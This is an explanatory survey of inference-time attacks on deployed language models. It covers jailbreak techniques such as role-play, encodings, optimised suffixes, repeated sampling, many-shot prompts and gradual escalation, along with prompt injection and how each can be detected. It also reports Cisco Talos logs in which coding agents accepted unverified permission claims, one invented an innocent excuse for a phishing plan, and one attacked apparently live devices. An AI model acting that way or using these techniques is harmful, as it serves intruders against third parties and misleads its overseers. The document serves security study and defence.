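# Inference-Time Attacks on Deployed Language Models and Their Detection

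## How a served language model handles a request, and who can attack it

An inference-time attack targets a language model while it is running, after its developer has finished training it. Li and Fung, in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, distinguish these attacks from training-time attacks, in which someone corrupts the training data or the model before release. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their models on their own or rented computers and let others use them through an app or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. A model offered this way is called a served model. Its provider has little control over who writes the text that goes into it, and most attackers exploit this. Some word a request so that the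 model complies when it would otherwise refuse, others plant instructions in a web page that the model will later process, and others send thousands of queries to copy the model or use up its capacity.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose an airline has built a support assistant on a rented model, and a customer asks whether she can move her flight. The airline is the operator, the company that builds a product on the provider's model. The customer's question is a small part of the context, the text the model receives. The service puts the system prompt, which holds the airline's standing instructions, before the question, and may add fare rules retrieved by a search after it. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write this context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, for system prompt, user message and data segments. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as material to work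 on.

No mechanism in the system enforces that. The service joins all the parts into one sequence, with markers where each part begins, and the model has to learn what the markers mean during training. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the lack of a boundary between data and instructions as one reason injected instructions work. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) also says that instructions and data share one context window, with no cryptographic barrier between them.

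Before the model processes the sequence, the service splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically about 100,000 entries. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, including its own answer. Early GPT-style models had windows of one or two thousand tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has a window of 128,000, and some recent commercial models have larger ones, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026). A window of 128,000 tokens can hold a novel, so a single request can contain a great deal of text written by people who are neither the operator nor the user.

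The first phase of computation is prefill. The model passes the prompt's tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each token's computation depends on the tokens before it, but because the whole prompt is already available, the model can process it in parallel or in large chunks, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains.

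Each layer stores keys and values, vectors that are needed again to compute later tokens, in the key-value cache. The cache's size in bytes is 2 × L × H × D × S × b, for L layers, H key-value heads (units that work side by side within a layer), D numbers per head, S tokens and b bytes per number. For a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for one request of 128K tokens. An H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GiB of memory according to Li and colleagues. A few customers with very long prompts can therefore crowd out many with short ones.

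Prefill produces the first token of the answer, and decoding produces the rest one at a time. At each decoding step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the service picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes this loop as ending when the model generates a special end-of-sequence token. Each step must wait for the previous one to finish, so most services stream the answer, letting the customer read the first words while the model is still generating the rest.

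If she asks a follow-up question, the service can reuse the cached history and process only the new tokens, which *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls append prefill. Services can also share cached text between customers whose prompts begin with the same text, such as the airline's system prompt. Sharing saves computation, but it also means that the speed of one customer's answer can depend on what other people have sent. Li and colleagues list isolation as an open problem for shared caches.

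The model may also write a tool call, a structured request such as "look up this booking", instead of an answer. Software outside the model executes the call and adds the result to the sequence, and the model runs again. An agent is a system that repeats this loop on its own towards a goal.

Refusal training largely determines which requests a model declines. Before release, the developer trains the model further on examples of harmful requests answered with refusals. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of prompt security, note that such training has to balance robustness against over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Refusal training makes a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful request but does not add a fixed rule that guarantees one, so rewording the request can produce a different continuation.

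### Where the provider can check

Hong and colleagues sort published detectors by whether they examine the input, the model's internal state or the output. A detector can also examine the tool calls and logs in the software around the model.

A check on the input can run before the model does any computation and can block the request outright. However, it uses only the request, so it cannot determine whether the model would have refused anyway. A detector inside the model uses the activations, which the model computes for the entire prompt during prefill. The detector can therefore score a request before the customer sees any of the response, and most of the computation it needs is already done. Only whoever runs the model can use such a detector, which normally rules out the airline because it rents its model through an API.

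The output shows whether the model has given harmful help, but streaming makes it awkward to check. If the service holds the answer back until it is complete, the customer sees nothing in the meantime. If it checks during streaming, it has to judge unfinished sentences, and the customer has already received any text sent before the check flags a problem.

A tool call turns the model's text into an action, such as sending an email or changing a booking. The software that runs the call can first compare it with what the user asked for, hold it for a person's approval, or refuse to run it. Reviewing logs can't stop an answer that has already been sent, but it lets a provider compare thousands of requests from different accounts, and some attacks can only be detected at that scale.

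### Who attacks, and from which position

Attackers differ in what they can put into the service and what comes back to them.

| Position | Sends | Sees | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Messages, reworded and repeated at will | Answers and refusals | Forbidden help, or the operator's hidden instructions |
| Author of content the model processes | A web page, email, file or tool result | Often nothing, unless the model's action reaches them | An action against the user, such as a leak of private data |
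| Client who wants to copy the model | Large numbers of ordinary-looking queries | Answers, and sometimes token probabilities | Material for training an imitation |
| Observer of network traffic | Nothing | Size and timing of encrypted packets | The subject or wording of other people's conversations |

Users have the best feedback because they can see when a wording is refused and try another within seconds. Li and Fung list two further points of attack, the system prompt and the beginning of the model's response. A client who builds on an API can often write the system prompt and sometimes the beginning of the response, but users of most finished products control neither.

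An outside author is in a weaker position. Damianakis and Psounis assume that such an attacker knows roughly what kind of application will process the text (a chatbot, an assistant, an agent) but not the exact system prompt. The author may never learn whether the attack worked, but needs no account to attempt it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes an attacking user, who is still an authenticated sender, from the author of a web page, who has no standing to give instructions. A provider can suspend an attacking user but has no account to suspend when the attack comes from a stranger's web page, and in that case the user is usually the victim.

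A client who is copying a model has the same access as an ordinary user, and any single query they send may be harmless. Other attackers use that access to extract secrets from the model or to exhaust the service with requests that take a lot of computation. A network observer, by contrast, exploits the way a streamed answer crosses the network in pieces, without ever interacting with the model.

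All four work without the served model's training data or its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Attacks that need either are a separate subject. Hong and colleagues call attackers black-box if they have only inputs and outputs, gray-box if they also get limited signals such as log probabilities, and white-box if they have the weights themselves. In practice these categories overlap. Attackers can use the weights of an openly published model to search for a string that gets past its refusals, then send that string to a closed model. Li and Fung describe strings of this kind that worked on both. They also report a gray-box attack by Labunets and colleagues that used the training-loss figures returned by Google's fine-tuning interface as a guide and succeeded against Gemini models in 65–82% of cases.

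### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A jailbreak is input that makes a model give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions even though the text's author had no authority to give them. The injection is direct when a user types it and indirect when it arrives in a document, page or tool result. A user's own message can be an injection because a user's authority is limited. For example, a customer using an airline's chatbot may direct her own conversation but has no authority over the airline's rules.

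Damianakis and Psounis compiled a rough order of authority from vendors' documents. The developer's hard rules come first, followed by the provider's system prompt, the operator's prompt and the user's message. Web pages, retrieved documents, tool outputs, uploaded files and text that a user merely quotes have no authority. No vendor has to follow this summary, and vendors disagree, for example, about the rank of the model's own earlier turns.

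People have mixed up prompt injection and jailbreaking for years. Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, modelled it on SQL injection, an old attack in which a database executes user input as a command. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the term to mean jailbreaking. By his test, as maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes it, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

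Researchers still disagree about how jailbreaking and prompt injection relate. Several treat them as parallel categories. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), for example, distinguishes them by the attacker's objective. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants something the agent must never do, such as help make a bioweapon, whereas in a direct injection the attacker wants something that would be acceptable in another context, such as revealing a pricing algorithm that an internal auditor would be allowed to see. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes them as successive steps of one attack, in which injection gets the attacker's text into the context and a jailbreak then gets past the model's constraints.

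In their 2025 survey, Li and Fung reject listing prompt injection and jailbreaking side by side as kinds of attack, because injection is a technique and jailbreaking is an objective. That distinction seems right. They also treat inference-time attacks in general as forms of prompt injection, with jailbreaking as one thing an injection can achieve. This is harder to accept, because a user who talks a model with no system prompt into a forbidden answer hasn't overridden anyone's instructions. Damianakis and Psounis use such a case to argue that the two categories overlap and neither contains the other. In their opposite case, an attacker gets a support bot to recommend a competitor, which breaks the operator's rules but involves no harmful content. An email that leads an assistant to write malware would be both an injection and a jailbreak.

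The overlap view fits the cases best, but the difference between jailbreaks and injections matters for detection. A jailbreak detector can check whether the content is harmful, while an injection detector has to determine who wrote it, since "forward the latest invoice to this address" is a normal request from the user and an attack when it comes from an incoming email. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* similarly concludes that an agent that withstands jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to direct injection.

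### Counting successes and errors

Most detectors return a score, and the service flags every input that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the provider. For example, a hypothetical test might contain 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses, here 30 of 200, or 15%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to 2 but let 60 attacks through, which gives rates of 0.2% and 30%. Moving the threshold lowers one rate only by raising the other, so the provider needs a better detector to lower both. The flag rate is the share of all inputs that the detector flags, here 180 of 1,200, or 15%. It is this high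 only because the test contains so many attacks. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than detected attacks.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. It differs from the false negative rate because an attack that the detector misses can still fail. If the model refuses 18 of the 30 attacks that the detector missed and the other 12 succeed, the attack success rate is 12 of 200 attempts, or 6%.

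An attack's published success rate depends on the model, defence, prompts and judge used to measure it, so two papers that report a rate for the same attack may have measured different things. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, with 100 harmful queries and three automated judges (programs that decide whether an answer counts as harmful). Some success rates were low because the model could not carry out the disguised request, so those rates are weak evidence that the model is safe. The judges' verdicts on identical answers also changed with the description of the forbidden behaviour they were given.

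An average over attempts can also flatter a defence. Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as a maximum:

sup over x ∈ V^k of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True]

The attacker looks for the text x, made of k tokens from the vocabulary V, whose response R most often meets the objective O according to a fixed judge. An attacker loses little when an attempt fails. In two public attack competitions, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective, but someone who made 100 independent attempts with a 2% chance each would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer.

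## How jailbreaks override a model's refusals

Refusal training makes a refusal likely but not certain, so a jailbreak changes the text to make another continuation more likely. Attack families differ in what they change, but most exploit a few gaps in refusal training.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that much later work starts from. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction about style or wording, the model's training favors both refusing and complying.

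They tested the idea on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 complied with one of them when they sent the requests plainly. It complied with seven when they also told it to open its answer enthusiastically, but with only two when the required opening was a neutral greeting. It complied with eight when they added rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when they reversed those rules. The effect therefore depended on the content of the instructions, not just on the presence of extra text.

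Their second explanation was mismatched generalisation. A model's original training covers many more kinds of text than its refusal training, so it may understand a request in a form it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64, which rewrites data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it couldn't follow the encoded text. The more capable models were more vulnerable in this case, and Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves.

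A third explanation is that refusals depend largely on the first few words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions. When they forced the version of the model without refusal training to begin its answers with a stock refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same change cut the rate for Google's Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. A developer can therefore get most of the visible benefit of refusal training by changing only how answers begin.

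The arithmetic is simple. For a request x and a harmful answer made of tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on,

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability that the model starts one, while barely changing the probability that it continues one already started. An attacker who gets the first token changed then meets little further resistance. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of models with and without this training token by token and found that most of the difference was in the first few positions. They suggested that this is partly because people who write example refusals do not write half a harmful answer and then stop. Reinforcement learning also scores answers that the model itself produces, and once those open with refusals, there is rarely a harmful opening to penalise.

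To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on a mix of ordinary harmless examples and 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. The table gives attack success rates on the 330 instructions.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Attacker varies the sampling settings and retries | 54.9% | 11.3% |
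| Attacker adds an optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The extra training almost stopped attacks that supply the opening of the model's response, but it only halved the success rate of adversarial suffixes. Shallow refusals therefore can't fully explain why suffixes work.

Models newer than those of 2024 have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, started newer models' replies with harmful text up to thousands of tokens long. Twenty-five tokens cut refusals from about 100% to under 10% in models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer openings, but refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma model with the deeper kind of training refused in 47–61% of cases, against at most 1.3% for the ordinary version, so the training helped considerably but did not remove the problem.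 These figures may make the models look somewhat less safe than they are, because Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases and would have missed a model that simply changed the subject.

How far into an answer safety training suppresses harmful text depends partly on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful text at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. Users who can't write the start of the answer themselves can still ask for a particular opening, as Wei and colleagues did with GPT-4.

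None of these experiments shows whether a jailbroken model failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined this question using the activations of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It found that harmfulness is encoded mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal a few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the earlier position, the activations for harmful requests that the models accepted still mostly grouped with those for other harmful requests. Some jailbreaks therefore weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place. This fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalisation, because the model still represents the request as harmful.

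*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that successful jailbreaks reduced refusal-related activity in both models it examined, but changes in harm-related activity differed between them. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart in Llama-3.1-8B's activations immediately after the prompt, and became separable only once the model had begun to answer. Zhang and colleagues read different tokens from Zhao and colleagues and included disguised prompts, so the results do not necessarily conflict. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal signals diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that jailbreaks exploit this gap.

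*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood, and that still seems true. Almost all the evidence about what happens inside the models comes from small open ones, because outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models.

### False claims of role or permission

The simplest attacks leave the request unchanged but add context about who is asking or what the model is supposed to be doing. For example, the user might claim to be a security tester or the server's owner, or ask the model to play a character who never refuses.

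A false claim of permission works because the model should help people who do have permission, and it cannot verify who does. A hospital's security staff may need the same help with the hospital's network as an intruder would. The model's developer has also trained it not to refuse legitimate professionals. Role-play adds a second pressure, since a refusal would break the instruction to stay in character.

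Role-play prompts were the famous jailbreaks of 2023. The most effective one that Wei and colleagues took from a public sharing site worked on 97% of their requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% against GPT-4. It never worked on Claude v1.3, which refused even a harmless question placed inside the same prompt. Anthropic's training had apparently taught the model to reject the role-play prompt itself. Claude v1.3 was still vulnerable to other attacks. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues tested got an answer from it.

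Well-known role-play prompts seem to have become much less effective. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, list a 10–20% success rate for role-play attacks but do not say which models the range covers. Plain claims of permission have remained more effective. In logs that Cisco published in August 2026, coding agents still helped in response to such claims.

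### Disguised and encoded requests

Another group of attacks keeps the goal of a request but changes its form. Hong and colleagues divide these into four kinds: altering the characters or the language, replacing sensitive words with milder ones, splitting the request into harmless-looking parts, and hiding its purpose inside a story or an academic question.

Mismatched generalisation explains the first two kinds well. The model has learned to refuse the plain request, but its refusal training didn't cover the altered wording, which it can still understand. Splitting works differently because each part may be a question the model ought to answer, so there is nothing to refuse until someone combines the answers. Hiding the purpose is close to a false claim of permission because it presents a harmful request as one of the many harmless requests on the same subject.

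A heavily disguised request can also fail because the model doesn't understand it. When Wei and colleagues used ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, GPT-4 complied with 16% of requests and refused 22%. The other 62% of its responses were unclear, often because the model could not handle the cipher. Success rates limited in this way may rise with more capable models, unless developers have extended refusal training to the new skill. Shida and colleagues put the success rate of encoding attacks at 5–15%, again without naming models. These low rates suggest that developers have covered the familiar ciphers.

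Combinations of jailbreak techniques are harder to train against because there are so many. The strongest combination that Wei and colleagues built succeeded on 94% of 32 requests to GPT-4, far more than any of its component techniques did alone. They counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking whether it was accurate or useful, so the figure somewhat overstates the practical danger.

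Shida and colleagues report a similar pattern in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. One known technique succeeded 14.3% of the time, and three together succeeded 71.4% of the time. This is weak evidence. The researchers prepared 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but the rates match the number of categories in which the attack succeeded, one of seven and five of seven, so they don't show how many of the 70 prompts worked. Combining two of the techniques also worked as well as combining all three, which doesn't fit the idea that each added technique weakens the model's resistance further.

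### Optimised suffixes

An optimised suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a person, that an attacker adds to the end of a request. A computer search finds it. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. For a request x, a suffix s and a compliant opening y made of m tokens, the search tries to minimise

L(s) = −log P(y | x, s) = −Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ log P(yᵢ | x, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

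The loss L is large when the model is unlikely to produce the opening and falls towards zero as the opening becomes certain. L is about 13.8 if the opening has a probability of one in a million and about 0.7 if the probability is 50%. The search repeatedly replaces tokens in s, using the model's weights to pick promising replacements, and keeps those that reduce L.

With this formula, the attacker optimises for a few words of agreement, not for the harmful content itself, and relies on the model to continue from there. This is why Qi and colleagues connect suffixes to shallow refusals.

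It is less obvious why a suffix found on one model should work on another, or on a different request. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, and tried each suffix on the other requests. They started from the refusal direction, v, which is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse less. They measured how far a suffix moves a prompt away from refusal as

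push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

where a is the activation for the request alone, a′ is the activation with the suffix added, and the angle brackets measure how far each points along v.

Suffixes with a large push transferred best, and requests that started less far along the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. These results suggest that a good suffix acts on refusal in general rather than on the subject of the request. If so, a second model with a similar refusal mechanism would also be vulnerable. This explanation fits imperfectly, since suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama.

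The four models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024. Results on other models vary widely. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* found GCG ineffective against both models it tested in 2025. That same year, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates above 50% for a group of automated attacks, including GCG, on open models with no added defence. It is therefore uncertain whether a suffix will carry over to a current closed model.

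### Attacks written by another model

An attacker can also use a language model to write jailbreak prompts. Usually, one model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the first model uses the score to improve the prompt. Hong and colleagues also describe versions in which several models take separate roles, and versions in which the attacker tests prompts on a substitute model to make fewer queries to the target.

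The resulting prompts mostly use the methods already described, such as invented roles, disguises and persuasion, but the attacker no longer needs the patience or skill to revise them by hand. In an early version from 2023, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the sensitive phrases in a request and then split those phrases up. This attack worked on 34% of requests against GPT-4 and 59% against Claude v1.3, where only three elaborate hand-built combinations did better. The researchers expected an arms race in which models would write attacks on their own safeguards.

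Zhang and colleagues found that a group of attacks, including two systems of this kind called PAIR and TAP, succeeded more than half the time on undefended open models. Hong and colleagues found that the success of these attacks changed with the model assisting the attacker, so each success rate applies to a particular pair of attacking and target models. A deployed model that passed a test last year may do worse against a newer attacking model, even if its provider has changed nothing.

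### Trying again

A service normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each try has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

Shallow refusals make this worse. If one unlucky sample at the start of an answer leads away from the refusal, the model is unlikely to return to it. Qi and colleagues tested an attack that varies the sampling settings and tries repeatedly. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 84.3% of one set of harmful instructions before the deeper training and 1.0% after.

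In practice, tries are not independent, mainly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success on half of a set of requests and a 0.001% chance on the other half. After 1,000 tries per request, an attacker will have succeeded on nearly all the easy requests but only about 1% of the hard ones, or about 50% of the set. Applying the average chance of about 0.5% to every request would wrongly predict more than 99%. After a few hundred failures on one request, an attacker has good reason to think it is a hard one. Failures can also be linked because the tries share the same wording, so changing the wording each time helps.

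*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper by Hughes and colleagues, automated this. Their program sent many randomly altered copies of a request, for instance with letters shuffled or capitals changed, and stopped at the first harmful answer. They found that success over a set of requests followed a power law:

−log ASR(N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

ASR(N) is the share of requests that the model complies with at least once in N tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. For a hypothetical model that complies with 1% of requests on the first try, the table compares this formula, with b set to 0.4, with the rate expected if tries were independent.

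| Tries per request | If tries were independent | Under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 48% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 89% |

The power law is somewhat better for the provider, but success still keeps rising with more tries, and each tenfold increase gets the model to comply with another set of harder requests. A tester can use the same curve to estimate from a few hundred tries what a persistent attacker would achieve with many thousands. The constants have to be measured separately for each model, and those in the paper describe models from 2024.

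### Attacks that build up within one conversation

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a long prompt filled with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The real question comes last. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their context, which is how they learn a new format or a small task without further training, and here the pattern is compliance. Anil and colleagues described the attack in 2024, after context windows had grown long enough to hold hundreds of examples. They found another power law, this time in the number of examples n:

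−log P(harmful answer | n examples) ≈ C × n^(−α) + K

C, α and K are constants for a given model and task. If K = 0 and α = 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of examples halves the left-hand side. A model with a 1% chance of giving the harmful answer after 16 examples would then have a 10% chance after 64 and about 32% after 256. Anil and colleagues also found that more refusal training raised the number of examples an attacker needed but did not flatten the curve, so the attack can still succeed if the model's context window is long enough.

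An attacker can escalate gradually without inventing any exchanges. In Crescendo, a method Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published in 2024, the attacker begins with an innocent topic and moves a little closer to the goal with each message. According to a summary by Shida and colleagues, it succeeded more than 70% of the time. The model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues from, so each new request goes only slightly beyond what the model has already given. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that models that would refuse a request outright carried on with a harmful answer once it had begun.

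A check that reads each message alone will miss an attack spread across several messages. "Can you go into more detail on the third point?" is an ordinary message, and whether it is harmful depends on what the third point was. Suppose a classifier flags anything that scores 0.5 or more, and five successive messages score 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15. It flags none of them, although it might score the whole conversation at 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch the fourth message, but also many harmless ones. The check therefore has to read the earlier messages and the model's replies as well.

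Many-shot prompts are in one respect easier to detect than escalation, because the invented exchanges are usually overtly harmful. A classifier that reads the entire prompt can therefore detect them, though a check limited to the final question would miss them. Escalation contains no such overtly harmful passage, and if the attacker divides the work among several accounts, the requests no longer appear in a single conversation.

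There is little evidence on how well escalation works against newer models. Hong and colleagues compared 20 attacks using only single messages, so their results do not cover escalation. Shida and colleagues inserted harmful tool calls into legitimate tasks that gpt-oss-20b was already carrying out, and report that this worked 98.8% of the time. They do not give the number of trials, so the exact figure is hard to use, but the result is in the same direction as Crescendo's.

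### What attackers typed in practice

Most of the attacks above come from researchers, who have reason to look for new and clever ones. Talos, the threat-intelligence team of the network company Cisco, looked at what criminals and other intruders had actually typed. It published the analysis on 4 August 2026, according to IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*

Cisco Talos' *keep going bro youve got this* examines prompt logs and related files that users had left on machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Cisco Talos used these files to reconstruct what each person was trying to do and how the model responded. The users included people building malicious software, people running criminal operations at larger scale, and people looking for vulnerabilities, some of them legitimately.

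Talos found that users mostly got the model to comply by saying they had permission. It found no sophisticated encoding. Claims to own the equipment were among the most common. Other users called the work a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its flaws, or a capture-the-flag contest, in which players attack systems built for the purpose. One Chinese-speaking user repeatedly said "capture the flag" while the assistant took more than 4,200 actions, many of them against what seemed to be live services, including surveillance cameras.

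In one case, a user wanted to send bulk email to old addresses under the heading of an account update. The model correctly objected that the recipients had no such account and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the user claimed that the addresses came from his own former customers, the model accepted this without proof, reversed its verdict, and invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

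Some users avoided having to repeat the claim. One wrote into the tool's persistent memory that every target was already approved, so the statement applied to each later session. Others split risky work across sessions and files. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided an intrusion among more than a dozen agents, gave none of them the whole plan, and described the tasks in neutral language. Talos found little or no sign of objections from the models.

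Models refused some requests, but the refusals often came late or failed to stop the user. One person who knew little about programming got working software for flooding websites with traffic by describing it as a stress test of his own network. The model began to resist when it became clear that he was controlling nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already built the basic tool by then. Another user was refused, switched to a model with no safeguards, and finished the task there.

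In other cases, the models asked for written authorisation, cited computer-misuse law, and refused to run an exploit against a live website. But they were inconsistent. The user who was refused the exploit also said "it's my own site" in other conversations, where the model went on to attack passwords.

Talos gives neither the number of logs nor the share of requests that the models refused, so readers can't calculate a success rate for any model. The sample also leans towards people careless enough to leave their logs behind, and more skilled attackers might use better methods and hide them better. Nearly all of the analysis concerns hacking, where permission determines whether an act is a crime. Simply claiming permission probably works less well for requests such as how to make a nerve agent, which permission wouldn't justify.

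Even so, the logs are a useful corrective to the research literature because they show that many people in mid-2026 could jailbreak models without an optimised suffix or a thousand retries. More training against strange-looking prompts would probably have done little to stop the most common method, because its prompts looked normal and the models had no way to check whether the claim was true.

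## How prompt injection works through documents, web pages and tool results

In an indirect prompt injection, the user wants something ordinary, such as a summary of a web page, and the attack comes from whoever wrote the page. A jailbreak, by contrast, usually comes from a user who wants a forbidden answer. According to Damianakis and Psounis, one scan of 1.2 billion web addresses found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

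### No boundary between instructions and data

A deployed model receives trusted and untrusted text as one sequence, so any token, including one from a stranger's email, can influence what it writes next. The model needs this influence to do useful work such as summarising an email. But nothing in the architecture limits the influence to the content of the summary, so the email's text can also change what the model does.

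SQL injection resembles prompt injection in that a database executes a visitor's input as a command in SQL, the language most databases use. But parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database never interprets that value as a command.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced developers to expect a similar cure. In the centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), he argues that prompts have no equivalent cure because inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark which parts are data, or try to detect injections,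 but all of these add a distinction that the model itself lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

His argument shows that a model offers no guarantee against injection, but not that injections will often succeed. Training could make a model rarely obey injected text, but its behaviour on untested inputs would still be uncertain, whereas a parameterised query works on every input.

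SQL also has a strict grammar, so a program can tell a command from a customer's name. English separates commands from data less clearly. Even if every piece of data were perfectly labelled with who wrote it, an assistant may still have to judge whether to act on it, because users sometimes want it to follow instructions in a document. For example, a user might tell it to complete the tasks her manager has emailed her.

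David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, which in security means a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers should assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the model's tools could do. He therefore puts more weight on restricting the system's actions than on keeping malicious text out.

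### A formal definition

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the definition that much later research uses, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. They describe a task as an instruction plus some data. The user's task is the target task, with instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ. The attacker's is the injected task, with instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. Without an attack, the application joins the two parts of the target task and returns the model's response,

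f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ)

where f is the model and ⊕ means that one text follows the other. An attack is a function A that turns the original data into compromised data:

x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

The application then returns f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃), and the attack succeeds if the model performs the injected task instead of the target task.

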